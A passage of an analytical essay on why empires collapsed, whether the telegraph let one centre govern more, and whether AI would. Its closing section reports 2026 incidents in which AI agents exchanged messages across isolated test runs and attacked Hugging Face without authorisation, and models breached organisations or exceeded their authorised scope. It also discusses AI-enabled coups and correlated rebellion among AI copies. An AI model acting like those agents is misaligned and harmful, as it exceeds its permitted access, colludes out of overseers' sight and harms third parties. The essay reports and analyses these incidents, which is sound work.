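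Adrian Goldsworthy argued in *How Rome Fell* (2009) that none of these enemies came close to matching Rome's resources, and he blamed civil war for its fall. From 217 until the end of the western empire, Rome rarely went ten years without one. Emperors came to care more about surviving than about governing well, and they divided military commands and provinces so that no subordinate could challenge them. This also made it harder to gather a large army against an invader.

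The order of events gives both historians some support. In 394 the eastern emperor Theodosius defeated the western army in a costly civil war. Twelve years later, Vandals and others crossed the Rhine. Within months a usurper from Britain, Constantine III, took control of Gaul. The government in Italy defeated him before it attacked most of the invaders. Heather can reply that the usurper won support in Gaul because the existing emperor had failed to defend it.

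Two comparisons suggest that neither cause would have been enough alone. The empire broke into three parts amid constant civil war in the third century, but emperors had reunited it by 274, when the Huns had not yet pushed such large groups across the frontier. The eastern empire had much the same laws and institutions as the western one in the fifth century, but it survived. It was richer and at peace with Persia for most of the century, and the sea protected many of its provinces from armies in the Balkans. The fall of the western empire therefore looks most like the last row of the table of strengths, in which two moderate changes together brought down an empire that could have survived either one.

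### The Mongols and the Inka

The Mongol Empire split at a time when no enemy could have broken it up. The great khan Möngke died in 1259 while campaigning in China. In 1260 two of his brothers, Kublai and Ariq Böke, each had himself proclaimed great khan at his own assembly, and they fought until Ariq Böke surrendered in 1264. In 1262 their cousin Berke, ruler of the Golden Horde, went to war with Hülegü, another of Möngke's brothers, who ruled Persia. Kublai won the title of great khan but never regained control of the whole empire.

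In September 1260 the Mamluks of Egypt defeated the Mongols at Ain Jalut, in Palestine. Hülegü had already withdrawn most of his army from Syria, possibly because of Möngke's death or because the region had too little pasture. The defeat stopped the Mongols from advancing on Egypt but did not threaten their rule over Persia, China or the steppe.

Disputed succession explains the split of the Mongol empire better than elite overproduction does. The Mongols chose their rulers by a mixture of seniority and election, so several princes could claim the throne, and each branch of the family had its own lands and troops. By Wang's count, only a third of the Mongol emperors were sons of their predecessors, and the emperors reigned for 10.8 years on average, compared with 17.8 under the Ming. The split limited how much territory one khan could rule, but the separate Mongol states could still expand,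 as Kublai's did when he took southern China in 1279.

The Inka empire had just fought a civil war when a much better-armed enemy invaded. The emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, probably of a European disease that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, and his chosen heir died at about the same time. Two other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought over the succession. Atahualpa's generals had just captured Huáscar when Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, seized Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532. Many of Huáscar's supporters and some conquered peoples, such as the Cañari, then helped the Spaniards.

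The civil war probably made the Spanish conquest of the Inka faster and easier, but it is harder to judge whether a united empire could have survived. The Spaniards had already conquered the Aztec empire in 1521, which was not fighting over its throne when they arrived. In both places they had steel, horses and many local allies, and smallpox or a similar disease killed large numbers of their opponents. However, one rebel Inka state held out in the mountains until 1572. If a disease from overseas killed the Inka emperor and his heir, the civil war was itself only partly an internal failure.

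### The Qing in the nineteenth century

The Qing dynasty ended in February 1912, four months after soldiers mutinied at Wuchang and most of the southern and central provinces declared independence. No foreign army took part, but foreign powers had defeated the dynasty repeatedly since 1839. After the Boxer war of 1900, they imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels, several times the government's yearly revenue.

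Wang argues that the underlying cause of imperial China's fall was how emperors protected themselves, not the Opium Wars or the Taiping Rebellion. In his account, summarised in VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, emperors had kept the elite divided since the Song dynasty. Powerful families turned to local affairs and resisted higher central taxes, which left the state too weak to deal with either rebels or foreigners. Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* describes the resulting trade-off as a "sovereign dilemma", in which emperors with strong states had shorter reigns than those with weak ones.

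Figures in *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, a comparison of three datasets, are consistent with this. The chance that elites would depose a Chinese ruler fell from about 55 per cent around the year 1000 to 20 per cent around 1800. Tax revenue fell from about 17 per cent of national output under the Song to about 1 per cent in the late Qing, so a count of deposed emperors would make the late Qing state look stronger than it was. According to the same page, rulers may not have intended this trade-off between security and revenue. The examinations that selected officials could have made coups harder by drawing ambitious families into the system.

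Elite overproduction may also have contributed. The number of counties hardly changed while the population nearly tripled, so many more educated men competed for each magistrate's post. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion, had failed the examinations four times. But one case is weak evidence, and China had produced disappointed candidates for centuries.

Rivals had also grown much stronger. In the Opium War, Britain had steamships that could tow warships up Chinese rivers against the wind and current. Even the Qing army of 1750 would probably have lost to such a force. Internal weakness better explains why China took so long to recover. Western warships also forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and its government fell in 1868, but the new government rebuilt the state quickly enough to defeat China in 1895. Qing decay came first, since revenue and order were failing before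 Britain attacked. Foreign pressure then made that weakness more damaging.

### Does extraction hollow out states?

Luke Kemp gives a broader account of internal decay in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on MOROS. He calls states and other systems of domination "Goliaths". He argues that they arose where a few people could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and rule over others who were hemmed in by deserts, mountains or the sea. Rulers then took more and more from the people and the land. Inequality grew, elites fought one another, corruption spread, and a small group made poor decisions for everyone. This weakened the state so much that a war, a drought or an epidemic could break it. Kemp adds that many ordinary people were better off after a collapse, and cites evidence that people grew taller after Rome fell.

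His theory explains why similar shocks destroy some states and not others, and it fits the finding that a state's risk of ending rises over its first two centuries. But inequality was high in most large states, including those that lasted. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Walter Scheidel argued that inequality usually rose during long periods of stability and fell mainly through mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. If so, great inequality shortly before a collapse may reflect how long the state had lasted. To separate the effects of inequality and age, researchers would need to compare unequal states that fell with equally unequal states of the same age that didn't. MOROS records dates but not inequality or taxation.

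The evidence on height does not show why Rome fell. A smaller population has more land and livestock per person, so survivors may grow taller whatever caused the collapse. The Mongol split also fits the theory poorly, since it began with a quarrel between heirs only about fifty years after the empire was founded. Hoyer and colleagues found that crises varied, which counts against a single path from inequality to collapse, though the same pressures could lead to different results in different places.

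### Large states and small ones

Even if every state decayed at the same rate, rivals would end most small states and internal collapse would end most large ones. Suppose that any state collapses at the age of 200 unless a neighbour conquers it first. If small states have a 60 per cent chance of being conquered in each century, only 16 per cent of them last long enough to collapse. If large states have a 10 per cent chance, 81 per cent do. The high share of internal collapses among the largest empires therefore does not prove that size causes decay.

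The evidence suggests that small states end mainly because of rivals. Neighbours annexed most of the states in Bennett's simulation. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable. Even a well-governed buffer state can lose its independence because of its location alone.

Empires with neighbours of similar strength are the hardest to classify. Western Rome and Sasanian Persia both had civil wars and dangerous enemies, and each problem made the other worse. More careful dating can establish the order of events, but it can't show what would have happened if these empires had faced only one of the two problems.

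Internal causes are easiest to identify when an empire was far stronger than any neighbour. The clearest example is the Mongol Empire, which broke up after its ruler died in 1259 without an agreed successor. Another is Qin China, which fell to revolts within 15 years of conquering its last rival, after harsh rule and a contested succession weakened its new government. Both broke up over authority at the centre, before they had time to decay slowly. These are only two cases, but they suggest that defeating every rival doesn't keep an empire together.

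Having no enemies may even make an empire less stable. According to the Complexity Science Hub, constant external threats required rulers to keep the population united and ready to fight, which sometimes led elites to support reforms that reduced unrest. Without enemies, an empire would have less reason to make such reforms.

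## Did the telegraph and railway enlarge empires?

Qin China and the Mongol Empire broke up although no rival could have conquered them. Both depended on messengers who took days or weeks to reach the provinces. The electric telegraph is the closest historical test of the claim that faster control, through cables or AI, would let one centre govern more. If slow messages had been the main limit on empires, the largest ones should have grown once the telegraph arrived, or at least held together longer.

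### From weeks to hours

In the last years before the telegraph cables, a letter from London took about a month to reach Bombay, six weeks to reach Calcutta and ten weeks to reach Sydney, according to *Colonial Communications*. Sailing ships had been far slower. Hill notes in *The Agency Problem of Empire* that a question to India and its answer could take two years when winds and seasons were against the ships.

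The telegraph first sped up government within India. In 1854 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, reported that the post between Calcutta and Bombay took ten days. His government had used the telegraph to complete an exchange of messages in less than a day, when the same exchange would once have taken a month.

Undersea lines came later because the early ones often failed. Companies had laid 11,364 miles of undersea cable by 1862, but only a quarter of it worked, according to *The British And The Electric Telegraph In India Part 3*. A lasting Atlantic cable opened in 1866. A line through Persia had joined Karachi to London in 1865, but it crossed several countries and was often very slow. India's most important cable opened in 1870 and ran from Bombay through Aden and Suez under British control. Australia joined the network in 1872 and South Africa in 1879. Overall, message times fell from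 months to hours, according to Taagepera.

As with relay posts, faster news helped most where soldiers were already stationed. Suppose London takes a week to decide how to respond to a revolt near Bombay, and a troopship takes five weeks to get there. A cable cuts the wait for soldiers from Britain from 72 days to about 42, but it cuts the wait for an order to reach soldiers already in India from 67 days to about a week.

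### Most of the growth came first

By Taagepera's figures, Britain already held two-thirds of its greatest area in 1850, twenty years before the Bombay cable.

| Year | Largest state | Area (million km²) | Three largest combined (million km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Russia | 17 | 45.5 |
| 1850 | British Empire | 23 | 57.5 |
| 1900 | British Empire | 30 | 66 |
| 1925 | British Empire | 34 | 70 |
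| 1950 | Soviet Union | 22.5 | 46.5 |
| 1975 | Soviet Union | 22.5 | 42.2 |

The three largest empires gained 12 million square kilometres between 1800 and 1850, and 8.5 million between 1850 and 1900. By 1975, when governments also had radio, telephones and aircraft, the three largest states held less land than the three largest had in 1800.

These figures don't rule out an effect of the telegraph on growth. By 1900 three states held half the world's dry land outside Antarctica, so there was less left to take. Britain might also have gained less in Africa after 1870 without cables to coordinate its ships and troops. But steamboats, quinine and machine guns arrived in the same decades, and much of the fighting took place far from any telegraph office.

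Taagepera suggested a different effect, that the telegraph and the aeroplane might have raised the minimum size of the largest states. The survival of Canada, the United States and Australia fits this. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 after being promised a railway to the Pacific, which opened in the 1880s. In all three countries, though, settlers who mostly accepted the same government had outnumbered the earlier inhabitants. Fast transport helped to unite people who were willing to be united, which was easier than keeping control of India.

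### More states and smaller ones

By most counts, there were about 50 sovereign states in 1900 and 65 to 75 in 1945, though the number depends on the definition. The United Nations now has 193 members.

Lake and O'Mahony (2004), in *The Incredible Shrinking State*, found that the average size of states nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876 and then shrank over the twentieth century. They tested the cost advantages of large governments, openness to trade, differences in what citizens want, and the type of regime, and concluded that no single factor explained the whole trend. In an earlier version of the paper, they tied the nineteenth-century rise to the growing number of federal democracies, which tend to be large. Openness to trade favors smaller states, because a small country that can sell abroad has less need for a large home market.

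But the average is a poor measure of empires. The data leave out colonies, including Britain's conquests in Africa. New small states can also lower the average even when no existing state shrinks. If there are 50 states averaging 1 million square kilometres, and 100 former colonies of 200,000 each become independent, the average falls to about 470,000. The areas of the largest empires are a better measure of how much territory one centre could hold, and they fell too.

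Cederman, Girardin and Muller-Crepon (2023), in *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size*, attribute the decline mainly to ethnic nationalism, the demand that each people should have its own state. Nationalism united states in some parts of Europe and split them in others. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues, in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, report that Europe had about sixty states in 1816 and only about a third as many in 1914, after Italy and Germany had united. The land empires of eastern Europe then broke up, and over the whole period splitting had the larger effect.

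### Who made the decisions?

The telegraph could change who made decisions within an empire without changing how much land the empire held. The clearest evidence comes from companies. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two technologies that most studies group together: communication technology, which makes it easier to ask someone else, and information technology, which makes it easier to find the answer oneself.

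In their theory, a firm weighs the cost of training a local official against that of referring problems upwards. Suppose it costs £100 a year to keep him trained for one kind of problem, and £20 each time he refers one to head office. It is worth training him for any problem that arises more than five times a year. If a cable cuts the cost of a referral to £2, he needs training only for problems that arise more than 50 times a year, and head office decides the rest. If, instead, better manuals cut the cost of training to £10, he can deal with anything that arises more than once every two years.

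Evidence from manufacturers in the United States and Europe supported the theory. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms whose software combined data on orders, stocks and machine failures. Workers and managers had less autonomy in firms with internal networks for messages. Bloom and colleagues compare these workers and managers to ambassadors, who once decided matters of war and peace on their own and now mostly take instructions.

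They also measured the span of control, the number of people one manager supervises. Information technology widened it, but communication technology had no clear effect. Faster communication could likewise fail to let an empire's ministers supervise more colonies. If a governor sends ten questions a year by letter and ministers spend five hours on each, he takes up 50 hours of their time. If the cable cuts this to one hour a question but he now sends 100, he takes up 100 hours, and the same ministers can supervise only half as many colonies. The comparison is limited because the theory concerns officials who don't know the answer, while an emperor also has to worry about officials who know it and lie.

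### Governors before and after the cable

Hill, in an unpublished draft, tested whether the telegraph made governors easier to discipline. An employer who can't watch an official may pay him more than he could earn elsewhere, so that he has more to lose if dismissed. Once a cable allows London to dismiss a governor sooner, a smaller premium should be enough. Hill collected the salaries of British colonial governors from 1864 to 1910 and compared pay in each colony before and after the telegraph reached it. Pay fell by an average of £34 a year, but the fall was not statistically significant (standard error £30). Average salaries for full governors ranged from about £3,100 in the Caribbean to £6,000 in Asia.

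Hill concludes that London did not rely on high pay to keep governors honest, but the test could have missed such a premium. Suppose a governor earns £500 a year more than he would in his next best job and expects to serve ten more years. If it takes a year for news of his misconduct to reach London and the order dismissing him to come back, he loses nine years of the premium, or £4,500. With an instant cable he would lose all ten years, so a premium of £450 a year would deter him equally well. Hill's data could not reliably detect a cut of £50.

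London also controlled governors by letting settlers watch them. Between 1848 and 1859, eleven colonies in North America and Australasia gained responsible government, under which an elected assembly controlled most domestic policy. Hill argues that people on the spot could detect misconduct far better than a distant ministry. London kept granting self-government after the cables opened, including to the Cape in 1872 and Natal in 1893. But it granted self-government only to colonies with many European settlers, and those settlers eventually used their power against London's wishes.

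Faster communication also did not protect governments from false reports. In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, governor of the Cape, wanted a war with the Zulu kingdom. According to Hill, Frere and a colleague falsified their reports to make the Zulu look like an imminent threat. The war came in 1879 and cost the British government £4.9 million. The telegraph cable did not reach South Africa until the end of that year, but Hill doubts that faster communication alone would have prevented the war, since Frere could have telegraphed the same falsehoods.

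Later evidence suggests that who was appointed mattered more than the telegraph. The International Growth Centre's *The recruitment and allocation of bureaucratic talent* describes research by the economist Guo Xu on colonial governors from 1854 to 1966. He found that governors with social ties to the minister who appointed them got better-paid colonies and then raised less revenue. This agency problem persisted after messages became faster, and the gap disappeared after the government took appointments out of the minister's hands in 1930, some sixty years after the telegraph reached India.

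### Railways and radio served the subjects too

In 1863 the tsar's government sent troops along its new railway from St Petersburg to Warsaw to crush a Polish revolt. But railways also helped the people these troops had to control. Between 1834 and 1922, minority regions of continental Europe became about twice as likely to produce a separatist movement, a war of secession or a new state once a railway reached them. Lines that shortened the journey from the capital reduced the risk, while lines that connected a region's towns with one another raised it. The effect appeared at once and then faded, and it was strongest in poor countries with weak governments.

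Schools and conscription can build a shared loyalty to the state, but this takes a generation, whereas activists can use a new line to hold a meeting the following week. Cederman and colleagues describe how states in western and northern Europe mostly assimilated their people, while similar efforts by the empires further east provoked revolts.

The same happened overseas. The Indian National Congress, which first met in 1885, drew delegates by rail from cities that had previously had little contact, and newspapers used the telegraph to report its meetings. From 1953 Egypt's government broadcast *Voice of the Arabs* to listeners in British and French territories. A private telegraph line between a minister and a governor favours the centre, but a network open to the public also connects the centre's opponents, who far outnumber its ministers and governors.

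### Why did the colonial empires end?

Historians have proposed several causes for the end of the colonial empires, and most also apply to the Soviet Union to some degree.

| Cause | Colonial empires | Soviet Union | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass nationalism | Congress in India | Popular fronts in the Baltic republics | Internal |
| Spread of weapons | Chinese artillery for the Vietnamese, 1954 | Little part in the break-up | External if a rival supplies them |
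| War exhaustion | Britain, France and the Netherlands after 1945 | Afghanistan, on a smaller scale | Mostly external |
| Superpower pressure | American pressure on the Dutch over Indonesia, 1949 | The arms race | External |
| Cost of repression | Algeria, 1954–62 | Georgia in 1989, Lithuania in 1991 | Internal |

War exhaustion explains when the colonial empires ended better than why they ended. Britain left India two years after the Second World War, deep in debt, but the Indian National Congress had already won most of the provincial elections of 1937. Portugal stayed neutral in the war and kept its African colonies for another thirty years. It gave them up in 1974 and 1975, after its officers, tired of fighting three colonial wars, overthrew the government in Lisbon.

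Repression became harder as empires' opponents acquired better weapons. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 men. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese troops with heavy artillery forced a French army to surrender. Yet India became independent without defeating a British army, so weapons cannot be the whole explanation either.

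Algeria is the best case for separating the effect of slow communication from the burden of repression, because Paris could telephone Algiers at any moment and fly in reinforcements within hours. France kept more than 400,000 soldiers there, about one for every 20 to 25 Muslim Algerians, and by 1960 they had largely defeated the rebel army inside the country. Large crowds still demonstrated for independence that December. In January 1961 French voters approved self-determination by three to one, and Algeria became independent the following year. France left because it was no longer willing to bear the burden of keeping control, not because of distance or a stronger enemy.

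### The Soviet break-up

Unlike an overseas empire, the Soviet Union had continuous territory, and Moscow could reach every republic by telephone, television and air. But in August 1989 about two million people joined hands across Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to protest against Soviet rule, and after the elections of 1990 the republics' governments answered to local voters. In January 1991 Soviet troops seized the television tower in Vilnius, and 14 people died, but no general crackdown followed. In August, officials attempted a coup to save the union, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union that December.

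Decades of competition with the United States strained the Soviet economy and contributed to the break-up, but the US government did not demand it. President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv on 1 August 1991 and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". The heads of the republics broke up the Soviet Union, much as provincial governors had broken up older empires. China's leaders, with similar technology, kept their country whole because they were willing to use force, as they did when they sent the army against protesters in 1989, and because their officials obeyed.

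Few secessions have succeeded since. The Mises Institute's *Breaking Away*, a book that argues for smaller states, names only a handful of new countries in the past twenty years, such as East Timor and South Sudan. The shrinking of states may therefore have reflected the end of a particular kind of empire more than a lasting trend.

### What the telegraph left in place

The telegraph removed the delay in news and orders, so ministers in London could settle disputes they once had to leave to a viceroy. It did not make reports accurate, give ministers more time or make subjects loyal. Aircraft later removed most of the delay in moving troops, yet the colonial empires still dissolved. This is strong evidence against the view that travel time alone kept empires small, but not against internal limits in general, since disloyalty and the cost of repression are also internal.

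This was far from a clean test, because rivals soon had cables of their own and any advantage over them was temporary. Daniel Headrick's *The Invisible Weapon* (1991) describes how Britain used its lead in cables against other powers. In August 1914 a British ship cut Germany's undersea cables, and in 1917 British codebreakers read a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Publishing the telegram helped bring the Americans into the war. Faster communication thus helped one empire against another without making either easier to govern.

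Too much else also changed between 1850 and 1975 to isolate the telegraph's effect. The same period brought mass schooling, cheap newspapers, modern rifles and two world wars. Nobody can say how long the British Empire would have lasted without its cables, though it might have broken up sooner. Researchers could learn more by comparing colonies that joined the network at different dates, as Hill did with salaries, to see whether revolts became rarer or shorter after each connection. That comparison would still show only how the telegraph affected parts of one empire, most of which joined the network within a few decades of one another.

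## Would AI let one centre govern more?

AI might help a ruler read more reports and check them, which the telegraph did not. How much more one centre could govern with AI depends on four internal limits: the number of reports the centre can process, the local knowledge that nobody writes down, the loyalty of its agents, and the work of coordinating them. No state has yet handed its administration to AI, so the evidence comes from shops, police forces, censors and tests of AI systems.

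### Reading every report

By 1850 the average Qing magistrate was responsible for nearly 300,000 people. AI could supply far more officials than any examination system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from a forecast that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If an AI system needed as much computation as a brain to match a human expert, the company could run between 1 million copies (10²³/10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³/10¹³). Even 1 million would have given the Qing, with 430 million people, one official for every 430 subjects.

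Someone still has to fit all these officials' decisions together. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could do this for a whole economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among its people and no single mind could take it all in. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both obstacles and will therefore shift decisions towards the centre.

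They model a headquarters with N local branches, each with its own manager. Headquarters can process information from only K of them. For those branches, coordination multiplies the value of extra effort by λ. A manager working without headquarters achieves a share α of what the two could achieve together. Central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

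With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, the condition works out as follows:

| Branches headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If headquarters can follow only ten of 100 branches, coordination must make effort twelve times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, coordination need only make effort about a fifth more valuable. But in this model, a manager who loses ownership of his branch responds only by putting less effort into it. He can't falsify the accounts or raise an army, which were an emperor's worst problems.

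Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take much of their evidence from American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' market share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of this happened before modern AI, and cheap imports and mergers may explain part of the rise.

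AI could also strengthen the provinces. Bloom and colleagues found that, in firms, software that helped plant managers find answers gave them more autonomy, while communication networks gave them less. AI does both jobs. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb points out that in a franchise chain much unwritten expertise is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out most of the local work. A restaurant owner could use AI to forecast demand without the chain's help. Similarly, a province that once relied on the capital's engineers and financiers might no longer need them. The capital could prevent this only by keeping the best systems to itself, but Goldfarb expects AI to spread as quickly as earlier computing technologies did.

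More processing also achieves little if nobody acts on the results. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect advanced AI to increase the power of states greatly, but they describe a field trial in which a model made less difference than it should have. The model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department then followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the model's warnings. Ottoman officials had much the same trouble with their courier records.

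### Knowledge that nobody writes down

An experienced tax inspector may sense from the state of a barn that the farmer is hiding grain, but be unable to explain how they can tell. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) describes most of the know-how in skilled work as tacit in this way. People build it up through repeated successes and failures, so it stays in their heads, and their time limits how much it can be used. A model trained on thousands of photographs of barns, matched with the results of later inspections, might learn the same skill. The government could then use the model in every district at once.

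In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, local managers should own their branches as long as they can't transfer their knowledge to others. Once AI can record and transfer that knowledge, the reason for local ownership disappears, and the benefits of coordination determine who should own the branches.

The centre would gain most where it can check facts without asking anyone. Satellite images and software that recognises crops would have exposed the nonexistent fields that officials reported under the Yongzheng emperor.

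Rare events are harder for AI to handle. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that any statistical model gives up some accuracy in unusual cases to do better in common ones. A model may apply a learned rule to a strange case with no sign of doubt, where a human official might rethink what the rule is for. The essay cites research on public comments to government agencies, which found that language models were good at finding common themes but poor at noticing a new problem raised by only a few people.

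This weakness matters to an empire because the first signs of a new kind of revolt are unusual. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in rare cases, but expect it to shrink as AI systems become able to learn from fewer examples. Much of the evidence for the weakness comes from older models, so its present size is uncertain. The weakness could shrink a great deal without disappearing, because past data can't include an event that has never happened.

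### Reports that people falsify

Rulers also face people who mislead them on purpose. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that AI could make dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. In a later essay, Farrell and Shalizi largely accepted Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's point that AI can combine records scattered across a large organisation. But they objected that officials write many of those records and know that their careers depend on them.

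Under Mao, China's provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain on the basis of the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The central government has also judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and some responded by inflating the growth figures. If their superiors ask an AI system to assess them instead, officials can have their staff write documents that will impress the system.

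More processing doesn't correct an error that all the reports share. Suppose 1,000 districts report their harvests, and each report is typically wrong by 20 per cent, at random in either direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only about 0.6 per cent (20/√1,000). But if every official overstates the harvest by 20 per cent, the total is 20 per cent too high, however many reports the centre reads. To correct it, the centre needs evidence that the officials don't control.

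Subjects also hide what they think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that rulers who punish dissent have trouble finding out what people believe, so some run secret opinion polls. The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls the effect on AI an "authoritarian data problem". A censorship model learns from examples of what people write, so the more people fear punishment, the fewer useful examples it has.

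Yang tested this with an AI experiment and a dataset of censorship in China. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), models censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. The loss of accuracy was larger in political crises, when people said what they really thought.

Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 posts would criticise the government if people felt safe. Repression prevents 900 of those posts, and half of the remaining 100 use coded language. That leaves 50 plain examples for training the model. If a crisis brings all the critics back, there will be 1,000 critical posts, twenty times as many as the model was trained on, and many will use words that weren't in its training data. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chinese users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned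 ones.

A repressive government can partly fill the gap with writing from freer countries. Yang and Margaret Roberts note in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable for AI systems used in repression. A repressive empire that ruled the whole world would have no such outside source, so it would have to rely on old texts or tolerate some open criticism. Newer language models may understand a coded phrase from its context without many examples of it, so Yang's result may overstate the problem for the systems of 2026.

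### What police cameras achieved

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues. They compared news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition technology.

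It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the police bought most where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets but not what the police have already bought. Weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest in areas that had invested more in facial recognition than in areas that had invested less. The government's money also helped the technology advance, as firms that won such contracts produced about 49 per cent more software in the following two years.

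News reports may miss protests, particularly where surveillance also frightens witnesses and journalists. Areas that bought more cameras may also have tightened control in other ways. Even so, the study is good evidence that AI can lower the cost of repression, and that cost helped drive France out of Algeria.

This is consistent with Yang's finding, because recognising a face is easier than detecting a hidden opinion. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) draw this distinction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, arguing that AI works well when the police already have a suspect but poorly when it has to search a whole population for potential troublemakers. Suppose it scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It will catch about ten of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either ignore most of the warnings or harass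 thousands of loyal subjects.

Greater accuracy or a second check could reduce the number of false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If accuracy rose to 99.999 per cent, there would be only about ten false alarms. A second check, also 99 per cent accurate, would reduce the 10,000 to about 100 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, and AI could make second checks easier to run. Their other argument, that people learn which behaviour draws attention and avoid it, is stronger. Careful plotters may pass both checks while careless innocent people fail them.

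Local officials can also use a working surveillance system for their own ends. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, depositors planned to travel there to protest. Officials reportedly turned the depositors' Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. Better surveillance of the public doesn't solve the agency problem if local officials control the equipment.

### Could copies be loyal officials?

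An empire could also try to remove the officials. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Truex quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that autocracies are less repressive than they might wish to be because they need people to carry out their orders. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that anyone attempting a coup, and even an established dictator, depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person, who could then discard even his closest supporters.

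Loyal AI officials might also be better at their jobs than loyal humans. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a dictator whose repression gives him more to fear if he loses power. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely. An AI system that was both competent and reliably obedient would end this trade-off.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman considered how far such loyalty could go among emulations, computer programs that would reproduce the working of a particular human brain. He argued that copies of one emulation could act as a single organism, with each copy willing to be deleted for the good of the group. Their owner could test an emulation in many simulated situations, save it in a state that had proved loyal, and run new copies from that state. The owner could then replace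 any copy whose loyalties began to change with experience with a fresh one.

No emperor could do anything similar. One governor's good conduct told him little about the next, and a governor who was loyal when appointed might change after ten years in a rich province. But frequently replacing copies has the same drawback as rotating governors, because each replacement loses what its predecessor learned about the place. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests a remedy. A company could run copies of its chief executive throughout the firm and combine what they learn. The combined version would be a new system, so the owner would have to test its loyalty again.

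Using copies of one AI as governors could also make revolts rarer but larger. If an empire has 100 human governors, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of rebelling in a given year, the chance that at least one rebels is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The ruler faces a revolt in most years, but nearly always has more than 90 loyal governors to help put it down. If the governors are instead 100 identical copies that all respond to circumstances in the same way, and the chance of rebellion is still 1 per cent, then on average no governor rebels in 99 years out of 100. In the other year all 100 rebel, and the ruler has no loyal governors to send against them.

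Real copies would fall between these extremes, because different instructions and experiences would make them behave differently. Testing could reduce the risk to far below 1 per cent. But testers can miss a flaw that appears only in a situation nobody thought to simulate, and every copy would share that flaw.

### What the agents of 2026 did

Incidents in 2026 cast doubt on whether developers could rely on their own agents. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation during a test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and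 about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

Anthropic's models also exceeded their authority. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations by its models during badly configured tests. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

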